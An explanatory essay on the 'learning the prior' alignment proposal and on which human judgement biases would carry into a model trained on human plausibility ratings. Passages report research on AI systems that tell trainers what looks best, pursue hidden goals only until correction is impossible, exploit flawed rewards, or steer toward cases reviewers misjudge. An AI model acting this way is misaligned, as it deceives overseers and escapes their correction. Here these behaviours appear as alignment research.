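# Which human reasoning biases would carry over into a learned model of human priors

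## What a learned model of human priors is

A learned model of human priors is a machine-learning model that predicts how plausible people would find a hypothesis before seeing the data it is meant to explain. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, proposed such a model in 2020 as part of a method for training other AI systems. The method addresses an old problem in learning from experience, which is that any finite set of observations fits many explanations. Two explanations can fit every case seen so far and still lead to different predictions about the next one, so choosing between them requires something besides the observations.

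In Bayesian statistics, a probability is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The prior probability of a hypothesis, or its prior, is how strongly someone believes it before looking at the data. Its likelihood is the probability of the data if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each hypothesis, then scales the results so that they add up to one. Each result is a posterior, the degree of belief to hold after seeing the data. If two hypotheses have the same likelihood, the one with the higher prior has the higher posterior.

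The usual illustration comes from Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). Someone wants a program that names dog breeds from photographs. Every husky in the labelled training photographs stands on snow, but some of the huskies in the photographs still to be labelled stand on grass. One rule that fits the training photographs is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. Another, which fits equally well, is that a picture with a lot of white pixels in its bottom half shows a husky. A neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, adjusted until its outputs fit the data) may learn either rule. If it learns the snow rule, it will misname the huskies on grass. Almost anyone would reject the snow rule immediately, even without knowing how to recognise a husky, because people know that a breed's name refers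 to the animal and not to the ground under it.

### The proposal

In *Learning the prior* (2020), Paul Christiano proposed building that kind of human judgement into training. His example is forecasting. Let D be a set of questions x from the last few years with their known answers y, and let D* be a set of questions about the coming years whose answers matter for planning. If both sets are small, a person can read all of D, learn from it and make the forecasts without machine learning. If D is small but D* is large, the person forecasts a random sample of D*, and a model trained to imitate those forecasts makes the rest.

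When D contains billions of examples, no one can read it, so Christiano places a text, Z, between the person and the data. Z might run to a few pages and contain some explicit models for extrapolating trends, a few background assumptions and guesses at various numerical quantities. Z is the hypothesis, a set of statements about the world that a person can read, judge for plausibility and use to make predictions. If a computer can find the right Z, the person never has to read D. Barnes's more explicit version of the procedure has four steps.

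1. People judge how plausible candidate hypotheses are before seeing the data. A model learns to predict these plausibility judgements, and its output is the learned prior, Prior(Z).
2. People take a candidate Z on faith, look at a single case x, and judge how likely an answer y is. A second model learns to predict these conditional forecasts, P(y|x,Z).
3. A search looks for the Z that maximises log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y|x,Z), where the sum runs over every pair (x,y) in D. As the search reaches unfamiliar kinds of hypothesis, people judge fresh examples of them and both models train again.
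4. People receive the best Z found and use it to label a sample of the new cases in D*. A last model imitates their labels and handles the remaining cases.

Few people could assign a probability to several pages of text. Barnes thinks it unreasonable to ask them to, and would instead show people two hypotheses, ask which is more likely, and fit the model to many such comparisons. Christiano likewise thought that people might find it easier to report a ratio, Prior(Z)/Prior(Z′), than an absolute probability. A ratio is enough because the search only compares candidates with each other.

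The quantity in step 3 is Bayes' rule in logarithms. If the cases in D are independent given Z, the likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of the terms P(y|x,Z), and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The unit is the nat, and a difference of 2.3 nats is a factor of ten in odds. Some invented numbers for the husky example show the effect of the prior. Suppose there are 1,000 training photographs, and a person following either rule gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 every time. Each rule then scores 1,000 × ln 0.9, or about −105 nats, on the data. If people find the rule about the wolf-like dog a thousand times more plausible than the one about white pixels, its total is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, higher, and the entire difference comes from human opinion.

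As described so far, the search returns the single most probable hypothesis. Christiano had in mind a version in which Z can itself express uncertainty. For example, Z could include the claim that R0, the average number of people one infected person infects, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2 and 3. The prior term then becomes a penalty for moving away from what people believed beforehand. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), a review of the proposal, concludes that none of the concrete accounts of the method yields more than the single best hypothesis. The difference is small for the study of human error, since people supply the prior either way.

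The model that makes conditional forecasts is trained to predict what a person would say given Z, and is not rewarded for being right about the world. When a reader asked what would stop this model from quietly storing facts about the data, Christiano replied that there would be no benefit, because facts change the forecasts only if they are in Z, where people can read them. For the same reason, if people misjudge what Z implies about a case, training rewards the model for reproducing the misjudgement.

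Step 4 also drew objections. The last model is itself a neural network, so the strange prior might seem to return. Christiano answered that people have already applied the lessons of D to the new cases, and that the network only has to interpolate between labels sampled at random from the same pool, which networks do well. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that a model trained on N human answers and then used on 10N more could give a catastrophic answer once in every 10N questions, and would probably go undetected in training. Christiano accepted this. The sampling argument bounds average quality, but failures too rare to appear in training need some other remedy.

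### Why replace the network's own prior

Every learning method has a prior, even if nobody wrote it down. In a neural network, the prior consists of whatever the architecture and training procedure make easy to fit. Christiano argues that this implicit prior is very different from the beliefs of a thoughtful person who had read the data. The network therefore needs more examples than it should, and it can generalise in ways its makers would reject.

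In a companion essay, Christiano argued that this is a safety problem as well as an inefficiency, starting from an idealised case. A prior P is universal if, for any other computable prior Q, there is some positive constant c such that P(x) > c·Q(x) for every possible body of data x. The log probability P assigns to the data is therefore never more than log(1/c) nats below the one Q assigns. With unlimited data this fixed handicap stops mattering, and any two universal priors reach the same conclusions, but with limited data it can matter a great deal. If the prior draws programs at random from a clumsy language in which every character has to appear ten times, the most probable explanation of a long record may well be a program that first sets up an interpreter for a better language and then states the explanation briefly in that language. Similarly, the best-scoring program under a poor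 prior may contain a reasoner that has worked out a better prior.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* sets out two dangers that Christiano saw in this. The first is that, on questions whose answers nobody can check, a network could learn to give whatever answer would look best to the people training it, which may well be simpler to learn than answering accurately. The second is that a system with some unrelated goal could predict well only as a means to that goal, for as long as people could still correct it, and might stop afterwards. Christiano's remedy was to give the system a good enough prior at the outset that no reasoner inside it could do better with a prior of its own.

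Christiano thought it unclear how serious either problem would be in practice. According to the review, the scheme probably does little about hidden goals, because a network that imitates human labels could still acquire them. The case for a human prior is stronger with the snow rule, because people have good reasons to reject it and a network fitted to the photographs may have none.

### What anyone has built

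Barnes called the method "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and it leaves large questions open. Searching over long texts is hard because text has no gradient, the signal that shows which way to adjust each weight during training. Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Even in vision, where people are at their best, teaching someone to recognise a breed from pictures is far easier than describing it. It is much less clear how anyone would write instructions about protein folding. Assigning a probability to a very long Z is also hard enough to need separate treatment.

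To get around the limits of text, Z could be a neural network with written notes attached, such as a note that a particular neuron detects dog ears. People would then judge whether the notes and the wiring make sense together. For example, a "husky detector" that responds only to snow, and not to ears or tail, would look implausible. About a year after the original essay, Christiano had come to expect that Z would have to look much like the weights of an ordinary trained network. Barnes was blunter on a 2021 podcast, which *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes, and did not think that they had "anything in mind here that actually seems like it would work", but still thought the direction was right.

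No one appears to have built a full learned model of human priors since then, but two pieces of work come close in different ways. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a system in which a language model proposes hypotheses in ordinary English, and a prior and a likelihood then reweight them. The researchers tuned the prior to human judgements, which makes it a small example of a learned prior. Tuning brought the system's generalisations closer to people's and raised its average accuracy on concept-learning tasks. This is encouraging, but the tasks were small ones of the sort that psychologists set volunteers, and a human-like prior ought to help with those because people thought up the concepts. The result provides little evidence about datasets that nobody can read.

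The other piece of work searches over text but has no human prior, since nothing in the search scores the text by how plausible a person would find it. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Caleb Biddulph and Micah Carroll (2026) kept a language model's weights fixed and had an optimiser rewrite its instructions in plain English to raise its reward. They chose three settings in which the reward had an exploitable flaw. When the optimised instructions led the model to exploit the flaw often, they usually described the exploit openly, so a person could read it and remove it. This supports the hope that a search over text can produce something readable. But in two of the three settings, no set of instructions produced as much reward as ordinary training of the weights, and in a few cases harmless-looking remnants of an edited text still caused some of the unwanted behaviour. A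 commenter on the work in June 2026 saw big similarities to Barnes's scheme and knew of no empirical study of the scheme itself.

### The human as oracle

All of this assumes that human plausibility judgements are worth learning. Christiano acknowledged this, writing that for studying the machine-learning difficulties "we can basically treat the human as an oracle for a reasonable prior", and that researchers would have to relax the assumption later, as in any attempt to learn from people.

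An early critic objected that people are very bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements, and that this is the main reason we need science. The reply was that science mostly gathers data and measures likelihoods. Infinitely many theories fit whatever data it gathers, so someone still has to prefer some theories to others, and no available prior is better than that of a person given as much help as possible. The reply is fair, but it concedes that people are bad at assigning priors, and the best available prior can still be wrong in known directions.

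It then matters whether the errors are noise or bias. Noise is error that varies from person to person or from occasion to occasion and averages towards zero. Bias is error that goes in the same direction across people or occasions, so averaging does not remove it. A bias carries over when it appears in the trained model's judgements because it was in the human judgements used for training.

There are two broad ways to improve on a single person's judgement. Aggregation combines several people's separate judgements by averaging, voting or weighting. Amplification improves one person's judgement by splitting the question into smaller ones, providing AI assistants, or having AI systems debate while the person decides the outcome. Christiano expected amplification to do much to relax the oracle assumption, and also to let people use a Z the size of a library while reading only the passages relevant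 to the case at hand. This use of amplification is slightly more demanding than usual, because it must produce not only correct answers to questions but also the right degree of belief in a hypothesis before any of the data have come in.

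## When an error in human judgement survives training

A mistake that people make in judging hypotheses reaches the system trained on their judgements only if people make it consistently, the learned prior reproduces it, and the data in D don't correct it. The search for the best Z must then settle on a hypothesis that the mistake makes look better, which is more likely than it sounds. There are reasonable objections at each step, but several hold for only some kinds of error.

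### From people to the learned prior

Psychologists have documented consistent errors of judgement since the 1970s. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists several that could affect the people who rate AI outputs. They include favouring whatever came first or last, a tendency to agree, and egocentric bias, which may lead raters to endorse answers that match their own views. The paper warns that new biases may matter as the rating task gets harder, and judging a theory several pages long is very hard. Geoffrey Irving, in *Learning the smooth prior*, thought it difficult to get calibrated probabilities from people even for a single statement. (Someone is calibrated if 90% of the things they call 90% likely turn out true.) Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), who had 376 people judge the probability of propositions online, also note that individuals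 are not well calibrated and that groups can amplify their errors.

Some apparent errors may be sensible shortcuts, because a rule of thumb that saves effort and works in familiar situations may be the best a person with limited time can do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) discuss this idea in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* and think it would be extremely difficult to apply in practice. It would not help much here anyway, because a shortcut suited to everyday life can still give the wrong answer about protein folding.

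A model trained to predict what people say will also learn their consistent errors. No model fits its training data perfectly, which helps when the errors are random. A neural network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is still slightly more common than any wrong one. Bias, however, follows a regular pattern that a model can learn. If people consistently overrate hypotheses that tell a tidy causal story, a good model will use tidiness to predict their ratings.

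The model can also add errors of its own. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a system's answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the system learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models tend to score long answers higher, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives two possible reasons. Raters may like informative answers, which are often long, and the reward model may have learned to reward length instead of informativeness. Or raters may prefer length itself, especially when they are tired or cannot judge the content. Training data that separated length from informativeness would correct the reward model's error but not the raters' preference for length.

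Barnes's use of comparisons removes some errors before they reach the model. If people rate every hypothesis ten times too high, the factor cancels when they compare two. If they favour whichever hypothesis they read first, randomising the order within each pair turns the bias into noise. Errors that favour some kinds of hypothesis over others still reach the model.

Learning the prior means people no longer have to label each piece of data, but they still supply both terms of the score. The DeepMind document is therefore only half right to mention it among ways to sidestep improving human oversight. People's biases can enter through Prior(Z) or through the conditional forecasts P(y|x,Z), and the consequences are very different.

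### Errors in the prior

Statisticians usually answer worries about bad priors by saying that enough data will overwhelm them. Suppose two hypotheses, one true and one wrong, deserve equal belief before the data, but people find the wrong one 100 times more plausible. This error gives the wrong hypothesis an advantage of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. If people's forecasts conditional on each hypothesis are correct, and each observation favours the true hypothesis by 0.05 nats on average, the true hypothesis takes the lead after about 93 observations. If people had overrated the wrong one by a million to one, it would take about 277. The number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of the error, and D may contain billions of cases.

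The calculation depends on observations that distinguish the two hypotheses. If every husky in the training photographs is on snow, the wolf rule and the snow rule predict the labels equally well, so an undeserved 100 to 1 advantage for the snow rule is still 100 to 1 after a billion photographs. A few photographs of huskies on grass would change this. Suppose that on such a photograph, a person following the wolf rule gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and a person following the snow rule gives it 0.1. Each photograph then provides ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, of evidence for the wolf rule, and three are enough to outweigh the snow rule's advantage.

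This makes the statisticians' answer less reassuring, because a human prior is useful mainly where the data do not settle which explanation is right. Where they do, an ordinary neural network would probably find the right rule too. The prior therefore has the most influence where the data cannot correct it.

Repeated testing can correct poor individual judgement. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. By the paper's account, physicists accepted the aether without supporting evidence and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Such correction works well in physics but less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. A learned prior gets this kind of correction only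 from D, unless someone collects new data, such as photographs of huskies on grass.

### Errors in the forecasts

An error in Prior(Z) enters the score once, whereas an error in the conditional forecasts enters it once for every observation. Suppose people misjudge what the true hypothesis implies, and this lowers its score by 0.1 nats each time. This is about the size of the error if Z implies that the correct answer is 90% likely and people put it at 81%. If each observation should have favoured the true hypothesis by 0.05 nats, it now favours the wrong one by 0.05 nats, so more data adds to the error.

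The table shows the true hypothesis's lead, in nats, when people start by overrating the wrong one 100 to 1. A negative number means the wrong hypothesis is ahead.

| Observations | Correct forecasts | Observations that do not discriminate | Forecasts wrong by 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| 10 | −4.1 | −4.6 | −5.1 |
| 100 | +0.4 | −4.6 | −9.6 |
| 1,000 | +45.4 | −4.6 | −54.6 |

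In the last column the prior hardly matters. Even with a fair prior, the wrong hypothesis would lead by 50 nats after 1,000 observations, which is odds of about 5 × 10²¹ to 1. This happens only if the error affects the two hypotheses differently, because a misjudgement that subtracts 0.1 nats from both cancels out.

The mathematics behind this is the theory of learning with a misspecified model, meaning a set of hypotheses that does not include the truth. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where belief ends up in this situation. The answer uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far a hypothesis's forecasts Q are from the true probabilities P:

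D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P is the average number of nats per observation that someone loses by forecasting with Q when P is correct. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) states Berk's theorem using this divergence. If the learner's actions do not affect the data, belief eventually concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth.

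*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) illustrates the theorem with a learner who is sure that either A or B is true when the truth is C. To give an example with invented numbers, suppose a coin lands heads two times in three, but the learner considers only a fair coin and one that lands heads nine times in ten. The divergence from the truth is 0.06 nats for the fair coin and 0.20 for the other. Each toss therefore moves belief towards the fair coin by about 0.14 nats on average, and after a few hundred tosses the learner is practically certain that the coin is fair, even though it isn't.

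Later, *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proved a similar result for much richer families of hypotheses, and *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) studied learners whose actions affect what they observe. However, Berk found that when several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, belief need not settle into any fixed division among them. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) reports that Bayesian inference can be inconsistent even in linear regression, one of the simplest statistical methods.

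Human forecasts can produce misspecification even when the true hypothesis is among the candidates, because the search scores each Z as people apply it. If people misapply the true Z, there may be no candidate that leads to the right forecasts, in which case the theorem applies.

Berk's result implies that the winning Z is the one that brings people's actual forecasts closest to the truth on D. If the new cases resemble those in D, and people misread Z in the same way on both, people will predict at least as well with the winning Z as they would with the true hypothesis. A consistent misreading does harm when the new cases are different, or when somebody reads Z to find out how the world works.

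### How the search favours overrated hypotheses

The search selects hypotheses with high scores, so it favours overrated ones. Suppose a million candidates deserve the same prior and fit D equally well, and the learned prior's errors on them are random, with a standard deviation of 1 nat. The errors average out to zero, but the search picks the candidate with the largest error in its favour, typically about 4.9 nats, or a factor of 130. Random errors can therefore decide the result. A bias makes this easier because it gives a whole family of hypotheses the same undeserved advantage.

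Bowkis and colleagues expect a similar effect in research done by AI agents. Training for human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so those that remain are mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a note from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the point by comparing two distributions of questions. People might be wrong on only a small fraction ε of the questions they normally meet, but a trained system could still steer towards strange questions that lie almost entirely within that fraction. An error rate measured on ordinary hypotheses is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on hypotheses found by a long search.

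Barnes's procedure retrains the model on fresh human judgements, which is a partial safeguard. This exposes hypotheses that the model overrates but people do not. If people also overrate a hypothesis, their judgements will confirm its high score.

It is less clear how much worse a better search could make this. In a discussion included in Irving's essay, Rohin Shah argued that if a method rests on an assumption that is not exactly true, a capable enough AI system will eventually find arguments that exploit the gap. As one possible answer, Shah suggested that a slightly wrong prior might not matter in practice. Irving preferred a different one, that the gap need not grow with the intelligence of whoever is looking for it. Similarly, rounding errors in a numerically stable calculation stay within fixed limits however cleverly someone chooses the inputs. Irving also left open the possibility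 that learning the prior would not work at all.

If people never overrated a hypothesis by more than 20 nats relative to its rivals, the search could exploit no more than that, and about 400 observations worth 0.05 nats each would offset it. But there is no obvious reason to expect a limit that low for people reading several pages of unfamiliar theory. A limit on the error in each forecast would not be enough, because those errors add up over the whole of D.

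### Telling an odd belief from a mistake

One remedy is to estimate the biases and subtract them, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls "inverting" a model of human behaviour. This requires knowing which part of a judgement is bias, and nobody can tell that from the judgement alone. For example, one person may give a hypothesis a probability of 1% because of an unusual but considered view of the world. Another person, whose background beliefs support 10%, may also say 1% because the vocabulary is unfamiliar.

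Armstrong and Mindermann proved a version of this for preferences. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and irrationality. An observer who knows the person's behaviour π perfectly can conclude only that p(R) = π. Every R satisfies this equation for some p, because p could produce π whatever the person wants. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

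One might hope that the simplest explanation would be the right one, but it usually is not. Three very simple accounts fit any behaviour:

- The person wants nothing and acts this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants the opposite, and is perfectly irrational.

A sensible account is more complicated than any of these, because it has to include how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls a later estimate toward it, seems to be stronger when people price chocolate than when they price wine. Someone correcting for it would need to know how strong it is in each case.

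The same argument applies to beliefs as well as wants. For any set of plausibility judgements and any beliefs we attribute to the person, some pattern of error connects the two. The observer can tell that there is a mistake when the judgements break the laws of probability, for instance by rating a whole hypothesis as more likely than one of its parts. But the laws do not show which judgement is wrong, and they allow any number of strange beliefs that are consistent with each other.

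Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to make normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational, but they don't share all of them. In a study by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

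Modelling a bias can work under suitable assumptions. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) inferred a simulated person's tastes from where the person walked to eat. They built in hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overweight immediate rewards, by dividing the value of a reward at delay d by 1 + kd, where k sets the strength of the tendency. In one test the person went to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model without the bias inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. The model with the bias gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café and had given in to temptation. Treating a bias as noise can therefore reverse the conclusion, but 0.59 is not much confidence given that the kind of bias was specified in advance.

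*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tries to learn the biases from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the approach as starting with a planner that is rational apart from noise, then adjusting it to fit the behaviour of someone who is systematically irrational. The approach still needs a starting assumption, such as that people are close to rational.

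Plausibility judgements are harder to correct in this way, because few hypotheses have a known correct prior. Questions with known answers help a little. *Can we trust the judge* proposes studying the judges of AI debates with signal detection theory, which measures how well people can tell true from false separately from how readily they say "true". But a known answer does not settle how plausible a hypothesis should have seemed before the evidence. When a reader of *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers to compare against, part of the reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes get closer to the truth.

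A rough correction may still be better than none. Suppose researchers find that people overrate familiar-sounding hypotheses by 2 nats on average, and subtract 2 nats from every such hypothesis. If a hypothesis was overrated by 3 nats, the error shrinks to 1 nat. If it wasn't overrated at all, the correction underrates it by 2 nats, and the search will then find hypotheses that benefit from this new error.

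### Whether a better prior is available

In a comment on Barnes's essay, Richard Ngo raised the early objection that people are bad at assigning priors. He was concerned that only human plausibility judgements stop Z from filling up with specific claims about the world. Barnes supported the reply that no better prior is available by adding that, if people with AI help came to think a neural network's implicit prior was better than their own, they could adopt it. In theory, then, their prior should never be worse than the network's.

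Barnes's argument guarantees only that people end up with the prior they think best. This works if they can recognise a better prior, but a biased person may not be able to. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research on the bias blind spot, people's partial inability to notice their own biases. For example, someone who overrates tidy explanations will probably also be impressed by a prior that favours them.

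Recent experiments on AI-assisted judgement give the reply mixed support. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on safety-related tasks. People and AI systems made different mistakes, which left plenty of room to improve on both by combining them. Yet people with AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. On average, methods that merged human and AI judgements did only slightly better than the better of the two. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a similar result for CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of AI output. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

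Barnes argues that people should keep their own judgement where it is better and take the AI's where that is better. In these experiments, people often failed to do this, even though the tasks had correct answers. Choosing between two priors is harder, because there may be no correct answer to check against. Even so, Ngo's objection is not a reason to return to the network's own prior, which may well accept the snow rule.

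## Whether models trained on people reproduce their errors

A model can learn from the text people write, their ratings of AI answers, or records of their judgements in experiments. A learned prior would probably draw on all three. It would start as a language model trained on text and learn from comparisons much like those people make when they rate answers, and its target would be judgements that researchers had recorded.

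Researchers can ask a language model how likely a hypothesis is, or how likely people would say it is. A good model might answer the first question correctly and also correctly predict that most people would get it wrong. Many tests of bias in language models measure only the model's own answers, but a learned prior has to predict people's answers. A learned prior built on a model could therefore contain a bias that the model's own answers don't show.

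### Predicting people in experiments

The most direct evidence comes from Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) collected the records of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and rewrote each experiment as ordinary text. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, by continuing its training on this text. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. Training rewarded the model only for predicting people's responses, not the instructions around them. The work later appeared in *Nature* as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025).

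In the main test, the researchers trained on data from 90% of the participants and predicted the choices of the rest. A model's loss on each choice is −ln p nats, where p is the probability it gave to the choice the person made. The average loss per choice was 0.44 nats for Centaur, 0.58 for Llama without the fine-tuning, and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57% for the choice the person made.

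Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. One of those models was prospect theory, which describes how people's choices between gambles depart from the rational ones. Centaur has therefore very probably learned many of the errors that such theories describe. It also reproduced a human limitation when predicting other players in economic games. People in the original study predicted human players well but did badly with an artificial player with matched statistics. Centaur's accuracy was 64% for the human players and 35% for the artificial one.

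Centaur's advantage over Llama held up to some extent in unfamiliar settings. When a familiar task about spaceships was changed to one about magic carpets, Centaur's loss was 0.51 nats per choice and Llama's was 0.63. The researchers had kept logical reasoning out of the training data, and on logic questions based on a law school admission test, Centaur's loss was 1.65 nats and Llama's was 1.92. Losses on different tasks are hard to compare because the number of possible answers varies, but a loss of 1.65 nats means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of only 19% to the answer a person gave. Its predictions were much less certain on these questions, which are closer to judging a hypothesis than choosing between slot machines is.

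Centaur's critics point out that predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. Suppose someone switches once between two slot machines in 100 turns. A model that always predicts "the same as last time" gets 98 of the 99 later choices right, but it would never switch if it played by itself. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) therefore let Centaur play by itself, so that each choice followed from its own earlier ones. In one task, a machine that paid out 80% of the time dropped to 20% after 50 turns, while the other machine did the reverse. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Llama without Centaur's fine-tuning came closer to the expected pattern, though it was worse at predicting single choices. The comparison data came from a standard learning model, not from people, so this task is weaker evidence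 than the other two.

In another task, people explore more when they have six free choices left than when they have one, but Centaur did not reproduce this difference. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same task, but they compared total reward and a fitted measure of curiosity, while Namazova and colleagues compared how often each player chose the better machine. In a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data, the player must work out an unstated rule and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to the old rule and by losing track of the right one.

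Only some of this criticism applies to a learned prior, which scores each hypothesis separately without building on its own earlier answers. However, Centaur's predictions relied on a transcript of the same person's earlier choices, and a learned prior would have no such transcript when the search proposes a new hypothesis. The card-sorting result is more worrying because it suggests that a model trained on people can make more errors than people do in unfamiliar cases, and the search for the best Z is designed to reach such cases.

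Other critics object to Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it proposes no mechanisms of thought and would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing human behaviour shows that a model shares the processes behind it. A learned prior only has to imitate judgements, so it can be useful without a mechanism. But the lack of one makes errors harder to correct, because nobody can subtract a bias from a predicted judgement if the model doesn't separate the belief from the error.

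### A prior fitted to human judgements

Centaur predicts choices, and nothing in it corresponds to a prior over hypotheses. The closest existing experiment to a learned prior is still the system in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*. A small language model turns each hypothesis C, such as "powers of two", into a list of 384 numbers, φ(C), that summarise its meaning, and the prior is

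p(C) ∝ exp(θ · φ(C))

where θ is a list of 384 weights. Kevin Ellis, who built the system, chose the weights that made its predictions match people's answers as closely as possible. With so few weights, the prior can learn broad tendencies, such as a liking for hypotheses about colour, but probably not an error that appears only in unusual combinations of ideas.

People in these experiments saw a few examples and said what else belonged with them, without judging any hypothesis directly. The prior was then fitted to best explain their answers. The system applies a hypothesis by translating it into a computer program and running it, so apart from some random errors, it always applies the hypothesis correctly. If people consistently misapplied a hypothesis, the fitting would tend to adjust the prior to account for their mistakes, so an error that belongs in P(y|x,Z) could end up in Prior(Z).

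In one dataset, eight people rated which numbers belonged with examples such as 16, or 16, 8, 2 and 64. In the other, much larger dataset, 1,596 people learned 112 concepts about coloured shapes, with about 20 people per concept, by guessing which shapes belonged and then seeing the answers. With the fitted prior, the system explained 81% of the variation in people's responses on data not used for fitting, far more than GPT-4 alone. The system's accuracy at the task was within 3% of the human level.

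The system made some of the same mistakes as people. In one case the right answer was the largest shape, provided that it was blue. Both people and the system seem to have learned "the largest blue shape" instead. The two rules agree whenever the largest shape is blue, but if the largest shape is green, no shape fits the correct rule, while a smaller blue shape fits the learned one. This does not prove that the error came from the prior, because the prior could only weigh hypotheses that GPT-4 had proposed.

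Ellis also tried choosing the weights for accuracy instead of similarity to people. The system became slightly more accurate than people but matched their answers less closely. The best prior for the task was therefore not quite the human one, although the difference in accuracy was small on these tasks, which people had designed.

The system did not account well for errors that depend on the order in which people see the evidence. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system from Ellis's group that does reproduce them. People who first see 30, 31 and 33 conclude that the numbers lie around 30, and they keep this conclusion when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow, although every number except 31 is a multiple of three. If 31 comes near the end, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. The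 newer system keeps a pool of candidate hypotheses and revises it after each example. With 70 candidates, it showed the same order effects as people. Cutting the pool to 20 reproduced the stronger effect found in people who had to memorise three other numbers during the task.

The newer system's prior favours short descriptions, and nobody fitted it to human answers. In this account, the order effects come from considering too few hypotheses at once, not from the prior. Two other results support the idea that people consider few hypotheses. When people learned 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers, a version of the system that proposed only five hypotheses at a time predicted their accuracy better than an older program that searched through as many as 500,000. In a game of guessing a hidden rule, extra computation improved the system's match with people up to a point and then made it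 worse.

A learned prior would not distinguish between these causes. If people rate a hypothesis as plausible because they thought of few alternatives, the model will learn a high Prior(Z). Examining millions of alternatives in a later search will not lower that number, because the model predicts the judgements people made after considering only a handful.

### What language models take from text

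Before it had seen any of the experimental records, Llama predicted people's behaviour almost as well, on average, as the specialised psychological models. A model can evidently learn a good deal about how people behave from text alone. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) tests whether it also acquires human-like priors from text, using a method that psychologists developed for people.

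A researcher can use iterated learning to find out what a model believes about how long men live. The researcher tells the model that a man is 50 and asks at what age he will die. If the model answers 78, the researcher picks a new age at random between 1 and 78, asks about a man of that age, and repeats the process. The answers gradually stop depending on the starting age and come to follow the model's prior.

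The reason is a short piece of probability. Suppose the hypotheses h at some stage follow the prior p(h). The researcher draws data d from p(d|h), and the learner draws a new hypothesis h′ from its posterior p(h′|d). The probability of getting h′ is then

Σ p(h) p(d|h) p(h′|d) = Σ p(d) p(h′|d) = p(h′)

where the first sum runs over h and d, and the second over d. The prior therefore reproduces itself from one round to the next, and under fairly mild conditions the process approaches it from any starting point. The argument requires the learner to draw its answer at random from its posterior. A learner that always gives its single best answer does not satisfy it.

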